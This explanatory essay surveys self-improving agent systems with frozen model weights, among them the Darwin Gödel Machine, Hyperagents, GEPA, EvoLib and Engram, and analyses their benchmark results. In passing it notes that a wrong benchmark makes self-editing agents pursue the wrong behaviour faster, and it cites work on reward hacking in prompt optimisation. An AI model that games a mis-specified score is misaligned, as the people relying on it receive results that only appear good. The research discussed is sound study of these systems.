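The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score with OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025, and the models used are now well behind the best.

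Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The evolved agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of the whole text. They also made several attempts at a task, then called a model again to choose the best. Some of the gain therefore came from spending more on each task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run.

Selection also inflated the scores. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose by only 16.5 points. As with the agent designs for competition mathematics, the scores were noisy, so the highest-scoring agent was partly lucky.

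To find out which components mattered, the team ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the gain did not require a better editor. The rest may have required one, which is the first sign in these experiments that a system with frozen weights got better at improving itself.

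The version without an archive kept a record, since each agent inherited its predecessor's code, but it ignored the scores and gained almost nothing. Always editing the best agent did much better, so selection by score helped here, which the prompt experiments by Yang and Zhan Shi could not establish. Giving weaker agents some chance of being edited helped further. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents.

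The comparison has gaps. The full system cost more than twice as much as the versions with a fixed editor or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. The team ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7%, but reports only one figure for each reduced version. It also did not try independent sampling, which here would mean making 80 separate edits to the starting agent and keeping the best.

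### Moving the evolved code to other models and tasks

The team then put the evolved scaffolds around other models and gave them other tasks.

| Search used | Test used | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
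| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor in the original scaffold, but its score tripled in the evolved one. The search had not used this model, so the improvement must have come from the code. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which is small enough to be chance.

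The last two rows suggest the opposite. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent already scored higher on Polyglot than o3-mini did after the whole search, and the evolved code solved only about three more of the 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but it fits better with the search having mostly corrected problems o3-mini had with the original scaffold.

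In another experiment, the system evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on tasks in all the languages. The improvements transferred, but between fairly similar tasks, since a better way to edit files helps in any language.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for programming tasks, but an agent that learned to write better poems would not become a better programmer. The instructions for o1 are also specific to coding, and no agent can change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), first released in March and revised in November, addressed both problems.

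A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task part solves the tasks, and the modifying part edits the whole program, including itself. At first, the task part makes one call to a model, and the modifying part's entire instruction is to modify any part of the code in a given folder. The modifying part can look up earlier results and the number of rounds left. The model, tasks, evaluator and number of rounds stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in one preliminary experiment.

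The team tried the system on four tasks. On Polyglot, it raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. In paper review, an agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the robot was trained to walk forward, but the final test was to raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The team used the fourth task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, only to test transfer.

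A single search covered both paper review and robot training. The table gives median scores on test tasks that the search had not used, from five runs of 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed modifying part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
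| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than every version except the one that people had adapted to the new tasks. The hyperagents matched that version without people adapting them to the tasks.

The paper-review scores exaggerate the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A program that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. With the modifying part fixed, the median score was zero, so at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that got no review right. This ablation may therefore show mainly that the starting procedure rarely corrected the format.

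### Which part carries over to a new field

The Olympiad experiment tests the modifying part most directly. From each earlier run on papers and robots, the team took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot. The team froze its modifying part, gave that part 50 rounds to produce a grader, and measured how much the best grader improved on the starting one.

The median improvement was 0.630 when both parts were transferred, 0.620 with only the modifying part, 0.100 with only the task part, and zero with neither. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the modifying part. The task part's lessons were about papers and robots, which are little use for grading proofs. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing on this task, because their adaptations were specific to the earlier fields.

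The code suggests what the modifying part had learned. In some runs it had added a program that logged every generation's scores and calculated whether recent ones were better than older ones. It had also added a memory file for explanations and plans. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. According to another, a later change had made the agent accept 94% of papers. In EvoTrace's runs, models often put back lines they had deleted earlier, perhaps because the record lacked the reasons for deleting them, but this system began to record reasons without being asked.

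The formatting problem affects these results too. All the graders started at zero because they gave no valid answers, whereas guessing among the four possible grades would score about 0.25. Some of what carried over may be just checking the output format, which would be useful in almost any field but is a modest skill compared with judging a proof.

In a longer experiment, the team let the modifying part keep changing for 200 rounds. The median was 0.640 for transferred hyperagents and 0.610 for the original starting agent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Experience in other fields apparently gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the system's final level.

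The transferred procedure also improved ProofAutoGrader, the benchmark's own human-designed grader. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601, but the average size of the errors barely changed.

### Whether good agents have good descendants

Both systems favour high-scoring parents, on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks will also produce better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. For every agent in a finished search, the paper compared the measure used to choose parents with the best score among that agent's descendants.

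In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's performance was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, a similar system that builds on its best agent, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. An agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the number of tests the whole clade has passed divided by the number it has taken. Suppose agent A passed 4 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 30 of 50, while agent B passed 6 of 10 and its descendants 15 of 50. A's clade passed 34 of 60 tests, or 57%, and B's passed 21 of 60, or 35%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick A, while a system that looked only at the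 agents' own scores would pick B.

This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score after the team removed the branch containing that descendant. The clade measure has an advantage because it uses information about other descendants, which is unavailable when an agent is new. Each method's figures also come from its own search, so the comparison is not exact.

The better estimate reduced processor time more than it improved the final result. After 800 task evaluations from the same starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though some of that saving came from running tests and edits in parallel.

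Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested which agents make the best parents in *Beneath the Surface*. They took four groups of four evolved agents and had each agent produce three children by the same method. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the groups. But they measured improvement from each parent's own score, which puts high scorers at a disadvantage because their children have less room to improve.

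### Applying the four tests

It is easy to show that these systems retain their improvements, because an evolved agent is a set of files that anyone can run later. The improvement also depends on those files. With the same weights, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 59.5% with the evolved code and 19.0% with the starting code.

The evidence for accumulation is good but incomplete. Agents in the archive descend from earlier agents, and selecting which ones to build on made a large difference. Comparing these agents with ones made by separate edits to the starting agent would show how much inheritance contributed.

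Self-editing agents differ most from AlphaEvolve in transfer. AlphaEvolve's users have to supply a new starting program for each problem, while a scaffold can help with otherwise unrelated tasks that require an agent to edit files or keep track of results. However, the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that the gain on new tasks is small when the starting agent is already good. They ran Hyperagents and three other methods inside two established scaffolds, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with frozen weights.

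Across eight attempts at every task, Hyperagents raised the average accuracy of two scaffolds by 5.2 and 6.6 points on banking tasks, and by 1.8 and 2.7 points on command-line tasks. Most of the banking gain came from the 50 tasks that supplied feedback to the search, where accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points. On the 27 banking tasks kept out of the search, accuracy fell slightly in one scaffold and rose by about 2 points in the other. On the 20 command-line tasks kept out, it rose by about 3 points. When the team moved the agents to different benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.1.

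All 16 agents that the four methods produced also lost some tasks that the starting agent could do. In a typical result from Hyperagents, the evolved agent solved 13 banking tasks that its ancestor had never solved in eight attempts, but never solved 10 that its ancestor had. A rising average can hide such losses because the selector uses only the total. Learning in people and neural networks can also displace earlier abilities, so the system may still have learned, but the losses show that its record is less reliable than a simple collection of successful additions.

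Each search with Hyperagents cost roughly $700 to $1,200. The 2025 paper *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* looked at a broader class of systems that design agents automatically and concluded that the gains rarely justified the extra cost of designing and running the agents.

### Learning to learn

Researchers say a system learns to learn if experience makes its later learning faster or better. The evidence that self-editing agents do this is stronger than one might expect, given that their models' weights are frozen. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 41 of 80 new agents could still edit code when improved agents made the edits, compared with 26 of 80 when the starting agent made every edit. In Hyperagents, the part of the agent that makes edits could produce a working grader within 50 rounds if it had first practised on tasks involving papers and robots, but usually could not without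 that practice.

Learning to learn does not necessarily accelerate, however. Suppose the first improvement to the modifying part adds 10 points to the final score, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20. For progress to accelerate, each improvement would have to make the next one larger or quicker to find. The 200-round experiment showed no clear sign of this. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

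The fixed parts also limit what the system can learn. If the benchmark rewards the wrong behaviour, better editing will produce that behaviour sooner. A hyperagent can learn to keep better notes about its scores, but it cannot replace scores that measure the wrong thing.

### How far the frozen model sets the limit

No theorem prevents a scaffold from going beyond its model. The agents write Python, which can express any computation, so an agent could in principle write a program that trains a better model, though that would mean changing weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* mentions this possibility but leaves it for later work. In the experiments so far, a frozen model had to propose and implement each improvement, and the evolved agent still relied on a frozen model to solve the tasks.

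The choice of model often mattered more than the search. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* ran a search of 8,000 task evaluations with GPT-5 mini. This raised the score on SWE-bench Lite problems that the search had not used from 34.8% to 40.1%, about the same as the best human-designed scaffold with that model. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 raised it to 48.8%, with no further search. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests how well agents can build other agents, only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of a human-built agent, and 4 of those 5 ran on Claude Sonnet or Opus.

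But a model can score higher in a better scaffold without any change to its weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points from code that another model had written, far more than GPT-5 mini gained from its own search. This is probably because the original scaffold held Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 19.0%, whereas GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of SWE-bench before its search began. Improving a scaffold can recover ability that a poor one wastes, so further gains are harder to find once little is wasted.

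## Agents that carry written lessons from task to task

A record can be scaffold code, but it can also be plain text. Many AI systems save instructions, worked solutions and warnings from earlier tasks and put them in the model's prompt for new tasks. Patel aimed his saxophone analogy at this kind of record.

These systems differ in why a lesson stays in the record. In some, the software simply stores the lessons a model writes, so a mistaken lesson lasts as long as a correct one. In others, the software also selects lessons, keeping them or showing them more often because attempts that used them scored better.

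### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves a system's prompts while the model's weights stay fixed. A developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks for practice, another set for selection, and a scoring function that can return text, such as a compiler's error message, along with the score.

In each round, the software takes a prompt from a pool and tries it on three practice tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the reasoning and answers it led to, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. Its instructions are to include any specialised facts about the task, because the assistant may not have them later. The software tries the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score rises, the software adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise, it discards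 the prompt.

One of the test systems answers questions that require several Wikipedia articles. It searches once with the question itself, and then a model writes a second query. The starting prompt for that query was one line naming the input and output. The evolved prompt instructs the model to search for what the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

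GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto, and "Pareto" refers to how the software chooses which prompt to edit. Suppose the selection set has four tasks. Prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only task 4. The software drops B because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps C, although C has the lowest average, because no other prompt solves task 4. It then picks A three times as often as C, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Each task therefore works like one of AlphaEvolve's niches.

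With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the score over four benchmarks by 12.4 points. Always editing the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1, and editing any of the top four raised it by 5.1. All three rules select by score, so the experiment has no version without selection.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning. Their method, GRPO, has the model make 12 attempts at a task, then shifts the model's weights to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Training used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark.

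| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
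| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Over its full runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. Its total for all six benchmarks was about what reinforcement learning used on one. Agrawal and colleagues write that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts, but they count only the 678 it had made on IFBench when it found its best prompt.

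The scores are less one-sided than the average suggests. Reinforcement learning won clearly on AIME, and GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math was smaller than the value of one question. GEPA's largest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback named the articles that the system had failed to find, while reinforcement learning received only the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such detailed feedback may help a search whether it changes prompts or weights. It also cites a simpler prompt search that did about as well as GRPO overall, with GRPO ahead on some tasks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests that GEPA can fall behind because it makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones, so it may explore less.

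GEPA easily passes the tests for retention and dependence on the record. The evolved prompt is a text file, and without it the same weights go back to scoring 42.3 on HotpotQA. The evidence for accumulation is weaker, because Agrawal and colleagues did not run a version that always rewrote the starting prompt. Yang and Zhan Shi ran that control on a similar system and found that building on earlier prompts helped a lot.

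All the test questions were new, but they were of the same kind as the practice tasks except in IFBench, which tests types of instruction that the practice tasks did not include. GEPA's gain on IFBench was the smallest of the six, both with Qwen3 8B (1.7 points) and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini (4.9 points). Lessons transferred better between models than to new kinds of task. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from evolving prompts with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

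Whether the lessons are good depends on the selector. When the team reversed the score, GEPA produced a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10% by mixing trivia about honey and dolphins into otherwise correct instructions.

### EvoLib's library of skills and insights

GEPA needs tasks with known answers or some other outside score. Microsoft Research's EvoLib has neither. In *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026), a model starts with an empty library and fills it as it works through a series of tasks. The entries include skills, which are pieces of solutions, such as a function from a program or the steps of a sub-task. They also include insights, which are written warnings or tips, such as a reminder to scale the data before fitting certain statistical models.

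For each task, the software draws up to ten skills and ten insights from the library and adds them to the prompt. The model attempts the task and then evaluates its own work by writing tests for programs, taking a majority vote over several answers for mathematics, and estimating how many sub-goals it has reached in simulated environments. It then extracts new skills and insights from the attempt. If a new entry closely resembles an old one, the model merges the two.

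Microsoft's *EvoLib*, the company's own account, puts the reason for the next step bluntly: "memory alone is not learning". The software gives each entry a weight, which determines how often later prompts include it. Most of the weight comes from comparing attempts with and without the entry:

log(average score with it) − log(average score without it).

If attempts at one task average 0.6 with a skill in the prompt and 0.4 without it, the skill's score for that task is +0.41. If attempts at the next task average 0.3 with it and 0.4 without it, its score there is −0.29, and its average falls to +0.06. Skills also get credit if the attempts that produced them scored well. Skills that help on many tasks therefore appear more often, while the others appear less and less, though no one deletes them.

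Xu and colleagues compared EvoLib with several alternatives at the same cost, using older OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Competition maths | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | ScienceWorld | PDDL planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library, one attempt | 57.0 | 29.7 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 62.8 |
| No library, independent sampling | 74.2 | 37.2 | 67.5 | – | – |
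| No library, combining answers to the same problem | 67.2 | 31.7 | 70.0 | – | – |
| Raw past attempts (ExpRAG) | 60.2 | 25.0 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 39.4 |
| Lessons added to a growing list (ReasoningBank) | – | – | – | 56.7 | 62.8 |
| Notes the model keeps rewriting (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 66.7 | 35.8 | 65.0 | 55.9 | 65.0 |
| EvoLib | 77.4 | 40.8 | 70.0 | 57.4 | 72.8 |

Most of EvoLib's gain in the first three columns came from making more attempts. In mathematics, it scored 20.4 points higher than a single attempt, but independent sampling accounts for 17.2 of those points. The library added about 3 points in mathematics, 4 on BigCodeBench, and nothing on LiveCodeBench beyond what combining answers achieved. EvoLib returned to the same problems many times on these benchmarks, although it never saw the correct answers.

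PDDL, a set of planning puzzles, gives better evidence of transfer because the system encountered each puzzle only once. EvoLib scored 10 points higher than the model without a library, and most of that gain must have come from lessons from earlier puzzles. In another test, on BigCodeBench, a shared library also scored higher than a separate library for each problem, and giving every entry equal weight lowered the score.

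Letting the model judge its own lessons is risky because its reliability varied widely. On PDDL, every solution it accepted was correct, because the environment's responses made progress easy to see. On ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, only 30% of the accepted solutions were correct, and EvoLib led the next-best method by less than a point. The library still helped on BigCodeBench, though, where 44% of accepted programs were correct. Xu and colleagues credit the averaging, which keeps one wrong judgement from deciding a lesson's weight. They still expect the method to work best where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

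### Engram's archive for long projects

EvoLib's lessons come from many short tasks. Engram, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applies a similar idea to one long task. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's context fills up during a research project, and its work gets worse before the space runs out. Engram therefore uses a series of agents. Each one forms a hypothesis, writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results. Before it stops, it saves its code and logs in an archive and adds a summary, including what failed and why, to a shared research digest. The next agent starts with an empty context, reads the digest and looks up details in the archive when it needs them.

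The main test was to copy data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a post by one of Engram's developers, follows one run. With the first program, copying cost $772. The next agent restated the task as an optimisation problem for a standard solver, and the cost rose to $1,104. Another attempt failed. A later agent read why its predecessors had chosen this approach, simplified the problem and brought the cost down to $644. A search guided only by scores would probably have dropped the idea at $1,104. But the digest may not fully explain the improvement, because the researchers had recommended this formulation in their prompt for the run.

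Karimi and colleagues ran each version of the system ten times with OpenAI's o3.

| Version | Average cost of the best program |
|---|---|
| One agent | $902 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | $765 |
| A series of agents that pass on only the best code | $700 |
| Full system, with digest and archive | $662 |

Passing code to a fresh agent accounts for $202 of the $240 saved, and the digest and archive account for the other $38. Removing only the digest worsened results more than removing only the archive. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, Engram reached a cost of $622, compared with $626 for the best published human design.

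Engram's record clearly helps later agents build on earlier agents' work, so it passes the test for accumulation. Engram does not test transfer, because every agent in a series works on the same problem. It also stores lessons without selecting them, since each agent adds its summary whether or not earlier summaries of that kind helped. The summaries do report measured costs, which gives them a firmer basis than a model's opinion of its own work.

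### When rewriting damages the record

Stored lessons can also get worse as a model keeps updating them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. After repeated passes, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

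The first figure makes the damage look somewhat larger than it was, because the team picked puzzles the model had already solved. In a repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten passes.

Stronger models also declined when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without notes.

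Errors persist because each rewrite starts from the previous version. In a household game, for example, a rewrite can drop the condition for when a lesson about moving objects applies, and the lesson can then mislead the agent on tasks that require cleaning the object first. In an online-shopping test, one faulty routine kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Deleting that routine raised the success rate.

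To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do to its notes. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite them freely, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add notes and could not see the old ones. When it kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons, accuracy was 76.6%.

That seems to contradict the EvoLib results, in which raw past attempts usually did harm. A likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues selected and stored attempts they knew to be useful, often with correct solutions, while the raw attempts in the EvoLib comparison came from a model with no correct answers to check against.

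Rewriting notes without testing them is variation without selection. In Hintze's experiments with self-copying models, the parts of a text that selection did not act on also decayed. A simple remedy is to test each new version of the notes and return to an earlier one if it works better. *VisualEvolve* (2026) saves a copy of its library of visual reasoning skills after every round, scores each copy on a fixed set of validation tasks, and uses the best one. This rule would probably have kept Claude Sonnet 5 near its peak performance, although any peak is partly due to luck.

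| Record | What happens to a new lesson | Stored or selected |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA's prompts | The software discards it unless the score rises | Selected by results |
| *VisualEvolve*'s library | The software chooses the best-scoring version of the whole library | Selected by results |
| EvoLib's library | Later scores raise or lower its weight | Selected by the model's own judgement |
| Engram's digest | An agent adds it to the others | Stored |
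| Raw attempts in ExpRAG | The software retrieves it for similar tasks | Stored |

Choosing between whole prompts or whole libraries cannot remove a bad lesson if the good lessons around it outweigh its harm. EvoLib avoids this by weighting each entry separately, and *Position* recommends testing each change before saving it. Selecting later is a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the damage from faulty notes with GEPA, GEPA recovered only part of the loss, by instructing the model to distrust its notes.

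### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that written records could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After finishing a task, a model would write a few short notes for every later session to see, such as a company's preferred language. It would also write detailed documentation, which stays on disk for later sessions to search. A new model would inherit both.

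Only the short notes take up room in the context. The post imagines a context window of 1,000,000 tokens, half of which the model needs for the task at hand. That leaves 500,000 tokens for notes. If each task adds 1,000 tokens and the model does ten tasks a day, the notes grow by 10,000 tokens a day and fill the space in

500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days.

The post calls this close to a worst case, because a note can point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

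After 50 days, the plan relies on a new model to compress the old notes and perhaps to bring a longer context window. Halving the notes would free 250,000 tokens, enough for another 25 days. Halving them again every 25 days would let the system run indefinitely in the same window, but after four rounds the oldest notes would be a sixteenth of their original length. Repeated rewriting of this kind did a lot of damage in the puzzle experiments. Keeping the full documentation on disk reduces the risk, provided the model looks there when necessary.

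According to the post, notes work poorly today because they are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, so it must separate what it read in this session from what was already in its weights. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will react to the note. Reading notes is difficult too. Some models treat every note as important. In the post's example, Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations.

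The post suggests training future models to do both jobs better. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then attempt another task with those notes. The reward would depend on both results, with a penalty for length. About 89% of the second tasks would be similar to the first, 1% would be identical, and 10% would be unrelated, so that the model learns to ignore irrelevant notes. This would select for models that write useful notes, but it would not check individual notes after release. The author had not tested the idea.

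A commenter on the post objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but cannot become a world-class player that way. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found a similar limit in a much simpler game. GEPA wrote a prompt that made Qwen3 8B better at tic-tac-toe, but the model still played well below one of the study's reference players. It also became predictable, playing only 6 different games in 200 against one opponent, down from 96. The study's conclusion that further improvement requires changing the weights is too strong for tic-tac-toe, because a short program can play the game perfectly and a library like EvoLib's can store programs. The conclusion is more plausible for skills that nobody knows how to write down as advice or code, which may include much of what Patel wants from a video editor.

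## The same search with fixed and with updated weights

Researchers can measure how much worse a search performs with frozen weights by running it twice, once with the generator frozen and once while also training it on the search's own results. The trained version usually does better, by an amount that depends on what the frozen version can keep in its record and how long each version runs.

### What training changes that a record does not

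Each candidate x is drawn from G(x | θ, S), where θ is the model's weights and S is the record. A frozen system changes only S, so the prompt changes each round, but the distribution of answers to any given prompt stays the same. Training changes θ, which changes what the model tends to propose for any prompt, even one with an empty record.

The difference matters most for rare proposals. Suppose progress on a problem requires an edit that the frozen model writes once in ten million replies, whichever stored program it is given. Several of these experiments use a budget of 25,600 replies, which would give about a 0.26% chance of getting the edit.

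Suppose the edit is rare because it depends on a habit, such as estimating memory use before writing any code. The model shows this habit in one reply in 1,000, and one in 10,000 of those replies contains the edit. About 26 of the 25,600 replies will show the habit. If they score slightly better than the others, training can make the habit more common. Once half of all replies show it, the edit appears once in 20,000 replies, and another 25,600 replies have a 72% chance of including it.

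A database of programs would not have this effect, because a finished program need not show how the model arrived at it. A written note might, if the habit can be put into words. Training has a limit too, since it can strengthen the habit only if the model already shows it occasionally and it sometimes leads to a better score.

### A record and training, separately and together

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, tested all four combinations of searching with or without a record of earlier solutions and with or without training. Their system, TTT-Discover, works on one problem for 50 steps. At each step, the software picks eight earlier solutions and has OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b make 64 attempts to improve each. It then scores the 512 results, stores them and updates the model's weights. A run costs about $500.

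Reinforcement learning normally raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[exp(βR)],

where R is an attempt's score and β sets how strongly training favours the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training would leave the second attempt's probability roughly alone, because its score equals the average. With β = 2, the three attempts get 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60 times the average weight. Only attempts above 1 become more likely, so training reinforces the best one and discourages the other two.

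The test was to make a calculation used in predicting protein structures run fast on a particular graphics processor. The best human entry in a public competition took 1,371 microseconds. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the fastest program from each version of the search after the same number of attempts.

| | Frozen weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 5,352 | 5,274 |
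| Record of earlier solutions | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Adding only the record achieved 79% of the full system's improvement over independent sampling, and adding only training achieved 2%. But once the record was added, training cut the time by another 858 microseconds, enough to beat the best human entry.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *ThetaEvolve* for why training needs the record. As in the three-step example, a model without a record almost never gets every step right in one try, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. With a record, single steps succeed often enough for training to make them more likely.

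The table has only one run in each cell, and the result depended on the training objective. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the record but trained for the average score, the best time was 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with frozen weights. They say more tuning might have improved the reduced versions.

On their other problems, they compared TTT-Discover with independent sampling and with OpenEvolve, the open imitation of AlphaEvolve, both of which used the same frozen model. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, independent sampling reached 0.380906, which beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. OpenEvolve did worst, with 0.380965, but its long prompts filled the context window and cut off many replies, so this is not a fair test of a frozen model with a record. On a biology task, removing noise from single-cell measurements, OpenEvolve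 scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets that the search had not used, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for TTT-Discover.

### Whether the frozen version had stalled

A frozen system can catch up with more attempts if it is only slower, but not if it has stalled. *ThetaEvolve* provides better evidence on this because its frozen version also ran for longer. At each step, the software draws 32 parent programs from a database of up to 10,000 and has a small open model generate 16 edits to each. It then trains the model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the GEPA comparison. It gives a negative score to replies that repeat a stored program, because the model might otherwise learn to copy its best programs.

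Wang and colleagues used two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). The table shows averages over three runs. The longer frozen runs had three times as many steps as the trained runs for the smaller model, and about 1.5 times as many for the larger model.

| Model and problem | Better | Trained | Frozen, same steps | Frozen, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 |
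| 1.5B, third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 |
| 1.5B, Hadamard matrix | Higher | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 |
| 8B, packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| 8B, second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |
| 8B, third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
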